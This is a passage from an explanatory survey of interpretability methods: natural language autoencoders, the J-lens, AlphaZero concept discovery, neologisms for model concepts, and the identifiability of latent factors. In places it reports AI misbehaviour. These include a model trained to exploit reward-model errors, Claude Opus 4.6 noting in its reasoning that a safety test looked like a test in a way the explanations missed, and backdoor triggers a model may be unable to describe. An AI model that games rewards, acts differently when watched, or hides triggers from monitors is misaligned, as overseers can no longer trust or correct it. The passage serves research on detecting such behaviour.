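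| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, though very few of the claims in one NLA's text are true. Even with ordinary summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training, while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose.

Most of the reconstruction may depend on a few true details. The false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, still reached 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the passage in some regular way that the reconstructor can learn. Training did remove material that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence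 disappeared from the NLA's texts within 100 training steps.

Explanations seem to be more accurate for larger models. The same researchers report that the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but that 64% of its claims about a passage's theme were true, as were 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. A high FVE is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is accurate.

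### Living with confabulated explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the false claims confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation included the name of a chronicle that doesn't appear in the passage. Most false claims were related to the passage in this way. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle probably still moves the reconstruction towards Korean history, which would explain why training doesn't remove such errors.

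The researchers found that claims recurring in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They also tested claims by deleting them one at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

These checks cover only claims about the input, which can be compared with the passage. Claims about the model's own processing, such as that it suspects it is being tested, are more interesting but can't be checked this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the explanations mainly as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect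 that some training examples paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies, and they then found such examples.

An NLA can also describe something that a dictionary of features misses. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. An SAE supplied features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the general idea of a reward model's bias. The NLA's explanations mentioned that idea, although the NLA hadn't been trained on the documents that taught the model about it. An NLA for a later layer described some of the habits but not the general idea.

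It is risky to conclude anything from what the explanations leave out. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test. The NLA explanations mentioned this less often than the reasoning did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, but even the explanations for tokens right beside the written remark didn't mention it.

### Editing the explanation

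If an explanation describes something the model uses, changing the explanation should tell us how to change the model's behaviour. The researchers tested this with the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used, which begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends it with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned one. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor. With Δ as the difference between the two reconstructions, they changed the model's activation h to

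h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. At high enough strengths, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

This is reasonable evidence that the mention of a rabbit reflected something the model was using. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the explanation, because subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels whatever the two texts share. When the researchers replaced the activation with the whole edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6's rhyme didn't change. The same replacement did change the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the choice of layer may partly explain the failure on Opus 4.6.

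Adding a "mouse" direction might also just make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model plans its rhymes. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was given a system prompt stating that even numbers earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and steering with the difference, produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction did. The edit mentioned no number, so it seems to have changed something earlier in the computation than the choice of number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

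### What the missing variance could be

An FVE of 0.6–0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance may be detail too fine for a paragraph. An activation might hold faint traces of hundreds of earlier words, or a temperature to several decimal places, and 500 tokens of prose can't list everything.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that models can't put some of their information into language. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves differently when its input contains a secret trigger. The model might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

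Imperfect training probably also explains at least part of the remainder. The FVE was rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so longer training should improve it further, though each equal gain takes many more steps than the last.

One way to tell these causes apart would be to train NLAs with limits of, say, 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, each in two versions. In the "prose" version, a separate model would paraphrase every text before the reconstructor saw it, so that only the ordinary meaning got through. In the "code" version, the verbaliser and reconstructor could use the tokens however they liked. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of 500 tokens, so a code could in principle describe an activation very precisely. The three causes predict different results:

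| Main cause | Longer prose | Code instead of prose | More training at a fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail too fine | Error keeps falling | Lower error, but longer prose catches up | Little change |
| Content with no words | Error levels off | Lower error, and longer prose never catches up | Little change |
| Imperfect training | Little change | Error stays high | Error keeps falling |

The causes could all be present at once, and the experiment would then estimate their relative sizes. If the code version failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because a code might be harder to learn than prose. The prose version would also need a check that its statements are true. Otherwise a consistent set of false statements could serve as a code that survives paraphrasing, and content that words can't express would appear to be expressible.

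### The words an activation makes likelier

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, identifies the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. It isn't designed to reconstruct the activation. Shone and Dunlap used it to translate neuron outputs into words, but it is mainly used to read whole activations.

An older technique, the logit lens, feeds a middle layer's activation straight into the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for each token. This works well in late layers, but in earlier ones it often gives gibberish, because those layers represent things in a different way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds a translation step:

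J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is an activation at the chosen layer, and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The derivative, called the Jacobian, is a table of how much each final number changes when each number in h changes slightly. E averages these tables over token positions and 1,000 passages of text. The readout is then

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the result, W is the model's own table for turning final activations into token scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

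Because the lens averages effects across contexts, it finds representations that generally make the model more likely to say a word, and misses those whose effect on the word depends on the context. Suppose a layer has two latent numbers. In three contexts, a small increase in the first raises the score for "spider" at rates of 3, 2 and 1, and a small increase in the second changes it at rates of 4, −4 and 0. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens direction for "spider" is (2, 0), and the activation (1.5, 3) scores 3. The second number adds nothing to the lens score, although it has a strong effect in two of the three contexts.

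When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, tested a similar prompt on Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller open model with 34 layers. The J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens showed spiders and legs only after layer 26.

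### How much lies in the J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has one lens direction, and there are more tokens than the layer has dimensions. Adding up enough of these directions could reproduce almost any activation, so the J-space contains only the sums of at most k lens directions, each with a positive strength, where k is usually no more than 25.

In the earlier clock-face example, with arrows pointing to 12, 4 and 8, the J-space for k = 1 is just the three arrows, extended outwards, and most of the face lies outside it. Adding the arrows for 12 and 4 at full strength gives an activation at (0.87, 0.5). The nearest point on the arrow for 12 is (0, 0.5), which accounts for a quarter of the activation's squared length and leaves a remainder of (0.87, 0). If k were 2, the whole activation would lie in the J-space.

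*J-Space* chose k for real activations by adding lens directions until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. The typical k was close to zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in the middle layers. The earlier figure of at most a tenth of the variance is how much more those 25 directions explained than the same number of random directions. As the paper points out, this doesn't mean that the J-space takes up a tenth of the dimensions or holds a tenth of the information.

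Later layers amplify this small share. In the middle layers, the next MLP block responded up to about ten times as strongly to a lens direction as to a random one. It showed no such amplification for the output directions of individual neurons.

At most about 15% of the SAE features pointed along a few lens directions, excluding features that simply trigger the next word. Those that didn't mostly responded to grammar and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

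### What still works without it

To find out what the J-space does, the researchers suppressed the ten most active lens directions at each token across a band of layers. They spared any word among the model's ten likeliest next tokens, so that the test wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its answer. They then gave Sonnet 4.5 a range of tasks and compared it with an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model:

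| Almost unaffected | Fell below the intact smaller model |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Questions with a hidden intermediate step |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets and decoding a simple cipher |

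The model's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced the suppressed internal ones.

The researchers describe the tasks that survive as mostly automatic and those that fail as needing flexible reasoning. This description fits most of the table, but it fits trivia questions less well. They mostly ask for simple facts, and Anthropic's summary lists recalling such facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. The form of the answer may also matter, since most of the surviving tasks let the model choose from a few options or copy from a passage, while most of the failing ones require it to produce something new.

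Two experiments kept the information the same and changed only the task. In one, researchers swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

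The other experiment used line lengths, which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents along a twisting curve. When Sonnet 4.5 was only asked to continue a passage with line breaks in the right places, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping number directions didn't move the breaks. When it was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model must have had information about the length in both cases, since it broke the lines correctly, but that information appeared in the J-space only in the second task.

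### What a model can say and what people can name

People can describe some of the 90% of variance outside the J-space in ordinary words, such as "the number of characters in this line" or "the first digit of a page range". The J-space contains what the model is ready to output, which is different from what people can describe.

Tests with verb tense show the difference. The researchers trained a probe to detect the past tense and removed the part of the probe that lay in the J-space. A past-tense sentence shifted the probe's output by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed low on the lens's list. When they gave the model a present-tense sentence and asked it to imagine the sentence in the past tense, "past" rose on the list but the probe's output hardly changed. The lens therefore missed the tense of the first sentence, even though people have a word for it.

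This also helps explain how an NLA can recover 60–80% of the variance while the J-space accounts for less than 10%. An NLA's text can mention grammar, formatting and unfinished words, and the reconstructor can use what it has learned about how the model encodes them. The J-space component is only a sum of a few fixed directions, one for each token. The two percentages also come from different measures and partly different models, so the difference between them isn't meaningful.

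### Limits of the lens

Since every direction belongs to a single token, the lens breaks up concepts that need more than one. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears as two separate entries, and "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". This could explain some failed swaps. In 48 attempts at normal strength, swapping one number word for another never changed the answer as intended. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the tokens.

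The researchers tried two extensions. The "template lens" covers about 12,700 words, including those with several tokens. For each word, it averages the model's activations just before the word would naturally come next, then adjusts for how activations vary in general. It found hidden steps of up to four tokens about as well as single-token ones, but it sometimes showed the final answer too early and missed the steps in between. For the "oracle lens", the researchers trained another model to produce short phrases whose directions add up to the activation. On a piece of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", a fair description of the bug. It explained 31% of the variance when all directions were weighted equally. The researchers suspect it confabulates less than an NLA because its reconstructor stays fixed while the phrase-writing model trains.

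Even whole phrases would leave out some structure. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected. At some positions, even in the middle layers, the researchers couldn't make sense of the top words.

In the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise, either because those layers contain nothing ready to be put into words or because the lens can't read it. One experiment suggests that the boundary is real. The researchers fed the model blends of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit …". As the proportions changed, the activation changed smoothly in early layers, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched abruptly from one country to the other. The measurement didn't use the lens, so the switch isn't an artefact of it, but the early layers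 could still contain words that the lens fails to read.

The paper calls the J-space a "workspace", after a theory in neuroscience in which a small shared store makes information available to many specialised parts of the brain. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), including two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, discuss the comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They suspect that the figure of 25 active concepts is too high, because several tokens can describe one idea. Later tests support this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at once, and only one or two in any single layer. The neuroscientists also say that sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace has not yet been fully demonstrated, though the experiment with blended names suggests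 it.

Patrick Butlin and three other researchers, writing in the same collection as Dehaene and colleagues, question whether the comparison fits. In the original theory, the workspace connects separate modules, each of which does a sophisticated job on its own. Nobody has shown that language models have such modules. The models may instead consist of many overlapping circuits, only some of which read from the J-space. If so, it is unclear what sharing information with the whole system would mean. Butlin and his co-authors consider the case for a workspace inconclusive.

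This objection is more about the name than the measurements, since the swaps change the model's answers whatever the J-space is called. *J-Space* raises a more serious limitation for anyone trying to read a model. The lens can miss anything the model doesn't represent in a form ready to be put into words, so an empty readout may mean that nothing is there, or that the model is using something that isn't in that form.

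## Patterns for which people have no concept or no short description

If neither a list of concepts nor a paragraph captures what a latent unit represents, people may be missing a concept that they could learn. Someone who has never heard of a fork in chess, an attack on two pieces at once, can learn to spot forks from a few examples. Or the pattern may be so irregular that any accurate description would run to thousands of words, whatever concepts people had. Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people lack but could learn, because people have studied it for centuries and computers now play it much better than people do.

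### Human concepts in a system that never saw a human game

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether the network had still learned human chess concepts.

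In "Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero", researchers took some of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written rules for scoring features such as king safety and piece mobility. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

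The probes recovered many of these concepts accurately. They generally did much worse on the raw input and on an untrained network, so AlphaZero's computations had made the concepts easier to recover. The researchers also predicted the network's evaluation of a position from only the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. As training went on, the weights in this formula approached the piece values that beginners learn.

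Human concepts leave much of AlphaZero's network unexplained. Probe accuracy typically stopped rising around the tenth of the network's 20 main layers, so the later layers must be choosing moves or computing something other than the concepts tested. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into factors without using labels, they couldn't explain most of the factors in the later layers. Stockfish's score for threats also became harder to read from the activations as AlphaZero grew stronger. The network may have replaced this rough human measure with a better one, or it may still have represented threats in Stockfish's sense, but not linearly.

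At least one mismatch had an ordinary explanation. Among the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors, the probe was too favourable to White in 12, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. AlphaZero's network apparently looks slightly ahead, which is a familiar idea that the probed score didn't include because Stockfish handles it in its search.

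### Searching for concepts outside human play

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These differences probably reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training.

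For each position, AlphaZero's search supplies the line of play that it prefers and some worse lines. The researchers look for a vector v that separates them at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and a worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small sets most entries to zero. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

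Suppose a layer has three latent numbers. The preferred line's activations exceed the worse line's by (2, 1, 0) after one move and by (2, −1, 1) after two. The constraint as written allows a vector of zeros, so we require a margin of at least 1. The smallest vector v that works is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a margin of exactly 1 at both steps. It gives no weight to the second number, which is higher on the preferred line after one move but lower after two. Because v has to fit a whole sequence of moves, it describes a plan and not just a feature of one position. Comparing the preferred line with several worse ones makes it less likely that v fits by accident.

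Many of the resulting vectors represent familiar concepts or fit only a single position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues test whether another network can learn the concept:

1. Find other positions whose preferred lines satisfy the vector's constraints. These are the concept's "prototypes".
2. Choose a "student", the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version on less than 20% of the prototypes.
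3. Train the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes.
4. Test it on the remaining prototypes, and compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Choosing students in this way eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For the concepts whose results the researchers show, students learned much more from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students played the test positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further iterations of self-play.

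The researchers next filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions along which each set of activations varied. A concept's novelty score is the squared error when they rebuild its vector from the human games' directions, minus the squared error when they use the same number of directions from AlphaZero's games. For example, if the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the main direction is (1, 0) for human games and (0, 1) for AlphaZero's, the errors are 0.64 and 0.36, and the score is 0.28. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%.

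The novelty filter measures whether a concept is unusual in human games, which isn't quite the same as whether people lack the concept. It would count an idea as novel if grandmasters understand it but rarely get to use it. It would also reject any regularities in human games that no player has noticed.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The final test used four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or explanations for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

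| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. However, the grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. That much variation implies a standard error of at least 0.3.

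The study, which the researchers describe as a proof of concept, also had no control group. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen strange moves by AlphaZero may start looking for strange moves, and would then do better on any puzzle of this kind. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players. They could have tested it by having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, as they did with the student networks.

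One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster chose a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, White would have had a losing position.

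Every element of this plan is familiar to chess players. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They roughly describe the concept as improving the placement of the pieces and exploiting weaknesses, but that could describe much of good chess. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

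This grandmaster may therefore have learned to apply something that nobody can yet put into words. There were only eight puzzles, though, so the second four may have been easier.

### New words for machine concepts

If people learn concepts from machines, they will need names for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines that have different concepts, and argue that new words are the best way to solve it. They concede that existing words might describe any machine concept if the description were long enough. But someone who lacked the word "house" would have to repeat its definition every time, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

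A new word may also prevent a misunderstanding. If researchers find a neuron that roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative and call it a "sentiment neuron", they may assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. With an invented name, they would be more likely to check whether it does.

This problem may not disappear as models grow. Although models could converge on human concepts, Hewitt and colleagues expect models that surpass people to diverge from those concepts, because such models can do things that people don't yet know how to do.

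One method adds a word to a language model by training only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. The training examples are prompts containing the word, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

The main demonstrations use a Gemma model. In one, the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma never met the length limits on the test prompts when the request used "ensure", but did so much more often with the new word. In the other, Gemma was repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Choosing uniformly at random would give a 69% chance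 after ten guesses. A new word for "diverse" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

Both words convey a human idea to the model. A smaller experiment tried to convey an idea from the model to people. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, and trained a word to stand for whatever separated the highest-scoring answers from the lowest-scoring ones. When asked for "extremely" good responses, in the new word's sense of good, Gemma gave answers that scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. Reading the answers suggested that Gemma scored effusive language highly and refusals poorly. This is useful, but the researchers learned it by reading examples and described it in ordinary English.

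### Usable words that people don't understand

One objection is that being able to use a word is different from understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues agree that a new word lets people refer to a concept but doesn't by itself tell them what it means. The follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), shows how large the gap between use and understanding can be.

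They trained words for seven simple properties of an answer and then asked the model, a small version of Gemma 3, what each word meant. To check its replies, they replaced the new word in the prompt with either a longer description, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's replies to 12 questions, or a one-word synonym. In the results, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples:

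| Property | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions usually worked well, so the model can often describe a new word's effect in English. But when a description works poorly, a good one may still exist. People can describe frequent use of "like" in a few words, yet the description compiled from the model's replies did only about a third as well as the new word for it.

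Some of the synonyms worked even though they made no sense to people. In an early experiment, Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "single-sentence". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms". If controlling the model were the only test of an explanation, "lack" would be a fairly good explanation of brevity.

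They also trained a word for answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a Gemini model. People can define this property but would struggle to recognise it, since it depends on another model's calculations. With the new word, 67% of answers had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A user could therefore get such answers more often with the word than with examples, without being able to tell which ones qualified.

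The gap is the opposite in the chess study, where the grandmasters may have learned to apply concepts that have no name. Having a concept means being able to recognise a property, name it and apply it to new cases, and in both examples people can do only part of this.

### Counting the short descriptions

Other patterns may have no short description in any vocabulary. Suppose a latent unit sorts 2,000 inputs into "yes" and "no", and we want to describe the sorting in 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible 100-word texts, but 2²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², ways to sort the inputs. Even if every text described a different sorting, only about one sorting in 10²⁰² would have an exact description of this length.

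The argument doesn't depend on what the words mean. Adding a word to the vocabulary would increase the number of possible texts by only about 1%, so new words can't make most sortings describable. They can only change which sortings have short descriptions. A new word is worthwhile if a pattern occurs often, because people learn its long definition once and can then refer to it briefly. If patterns have nothing in common, each new word would help with only one of them.

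Allowing errors weakens the conclusion considerably. The more inputs a description is allowed to get wrong, the more sortings it fits. For 100-word descriptions and 2,000 inputs, counting shows that most sortings have no description with an error rate below about 6%, or roughly 120 mistakes. The counting argument doesn't rule out a description that gets 90% of the inputs right, which might be good enough for many purposes.

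*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) develops this kind of argument using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a function. In this framework, an explanation is a simpler function that approximates the model. Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different answer on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition, since an explanation that always agreed with the model would be the same function and so have the same complexity. The theorem also has little bearing on practice, where a single disagreement may not matter.

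Another theorem concerns functions that assign "yes" or "no" at random. Rao's proof shows that for nearly all of them, every explanation no longer than about 18% of a full table of the answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. For 2,000 inputs, that limit is about 27 words. Rao states the theorem for explanations almost as long as the table, but that can't be right. An explanation could list the first 1,800 answers and guess "yes" for the rest. It would be about 90% as long as the table and would typically be wrong on only about 100 inputs, or 5%.

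Rao also shows how the number of inputs to a function affects the length of an explanation. If the function is smooth, we can divide the space of inputs into boxes and give one value for each box. With ten divisions along each axis, two inputs require 100 values and six require a million. But some functions have much shorter descriptions, such as the sum of the inputs, which is easy to state however many there are.

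### What networks learn is not arbitrary

The counting argument applies to most possible sortings, but a trained network doesn't learn a sorting picked at random. If it did, it could only guess the answer for a new input, even after seeing the answers for 2,000 others. A network that does well on new inputs must have found some regularity, and regularity makes a short description possible.

The description may still be too long for people. A pattern could consist of a simple rule and 50 exceptions among the 2,000 inputs. If the exceptions are arbitrary, specifying them takes about 333 bits, or at least 25 words on top of the rule. Specifying 300 arbitrary exceptions takes at least 91 words. The network might make good predictions on new inputs because of the rule, but a full account of what it does would have to include the exceptions.

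It is hard to measure how much of a network's latent space is like this. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists. Allowing longer and longer descriptions, as in the experiment proposed for natural language autoencoders, would give some evidence. If accuracy on new inputs keeps rising slowly as the description grows to thousands of words, the pattern is probably irregular, at least relative to the vocabulary used. The unexplained factors in AlphaZero's later layers might be irregular, or they might only need a concept that nobody has proposed.

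*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) showed that a pattern can be regular enough to generalise and still be invisible to people. The researchers changed photographs too slightly for people to notice, but in a way that made an image classifier mistake, say, a dog for a cat. They then trained a new network only on the altered photographs, each labelled with the classifier's mistaken answer. The labels would have looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified unaltered photographs correctly much more often than chance.

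In one version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave all the training photographs of a given class the same wrong label. Anything a person could see in those photographs would then have led to wrong answers on the test, but the network still did much better than chance. For example, it learned something about real cats from pictures that looked like dogs. Ilyas and colleagues called the patterns it had learned "non-robust features" because tiny changes to an image can reverse them.

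The grandmasters learned from examples, but that approach would probably fail here, since people can't see what the examples have in common. The patterns aren't necessarily complicated. Some might have a short mathematical description in terms of pixel values, which people could state and calculate with, even though they could never recognise the pattern by looking at a photograph.

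## When the data cannot settle which concepts a model has learned

Even when people have a word for every concept that a model might have learned, several sets of concepts can fit the data equally well. Latent factors are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering them. Without such assumptions, even unlimited data may not determine them.

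### Rotating size and colour

Suppose a set of tomato pictures varies in size (s) and in colour (c), from green to red. We measure both in standard deviations from the average, and assume that they are independent and follow normal, or Gaussian, distributions. An autoencoder with two latent numbers could learn s and c. It could also learn

u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2

which are the same axes rotated by 45°. The decoder can draw the same pictures if it first undoes the rotation, using s = (u − v)/√2 and c = (u + v)/√2.

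| Tomato | s, c | u, v |
|---|---|---|
| Large and red | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Large and green | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| Small and red | −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Average size, red | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |

The scrambled encoder did much the same to horizontal and vertical position. It might seem that we could rule out such mixtures by requiring the latent numbers to be independent, but this doesn't work here. The joint density of size and colour is

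p(s, c) = (1/2π) exp(−(s² + c²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the centre, and rotation doesn't change that distance. The new numbers u and v are therefore also independent standard Gaussians. However many pictures we collect, they are exactly as probable under one description as under the other. But u has a correlation of 0.71 with both size and colour, and v has correlations of −0.71 and 0.71, so neither number means "size" or "colour". The same argument works for any other angle.

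Gaussian factors are a special case. If size and colour were instead spread evenly between fixed limits, the tomatoes would fill a square on a plot, and the rotation would turn it into a diamond. At the corner of the diamond where u is largest, v can only be 0, so u and v are not independent. Independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method, relies on this difference. If a linear mixture of independent factors produced the data, and at most one factor is Gaussian, ICA can recover the factors.

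Nonlinear mixtures remain possible, though. If two factors are evenly spread, we can replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert the results back to percentiles. A tomato at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for colour has Gaussian values of about 1 and 0. Rotation gives 0.71 and −0.71, which correspond to the 76th and 24th percentiles. The new numbers are independent and evenly spread, like the originals, but each depends on both size and colour.

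### The impossibility theorem

A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor changes only one latent number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can learn such a representation in general from unlabelled data alone. Their theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors z with a probability density. For every such set, infinitely many reversible functions f meet two conditions:

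- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, every component of f(z) depends on every factor in z.

For any model that generates images from z, there is therefore another model that generates the same images from f(z). A representation that is disentangled for one model is entangled for the other, and no method can determine from the images alone which model is correct.

The theorem applies when there is no supervision and no assumption about the model or the data. We need an assumption about the model so that training leads to one solution, and an assumption about the data so that this solution matches the real factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, so some methods could still succeed in practice.

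To find out whether they do, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, including versions of dSprites. They compared six methods, each at six strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. All six are versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder gives a range for each latent number instead of an exact value. Training also pushes the latent numbers towards independent standard Gaussians.

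The researchers scored each model by comparing its latent numbers with the true factors. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases, a run with poor settings scored higher than one with good settings because it had a luckier seed.

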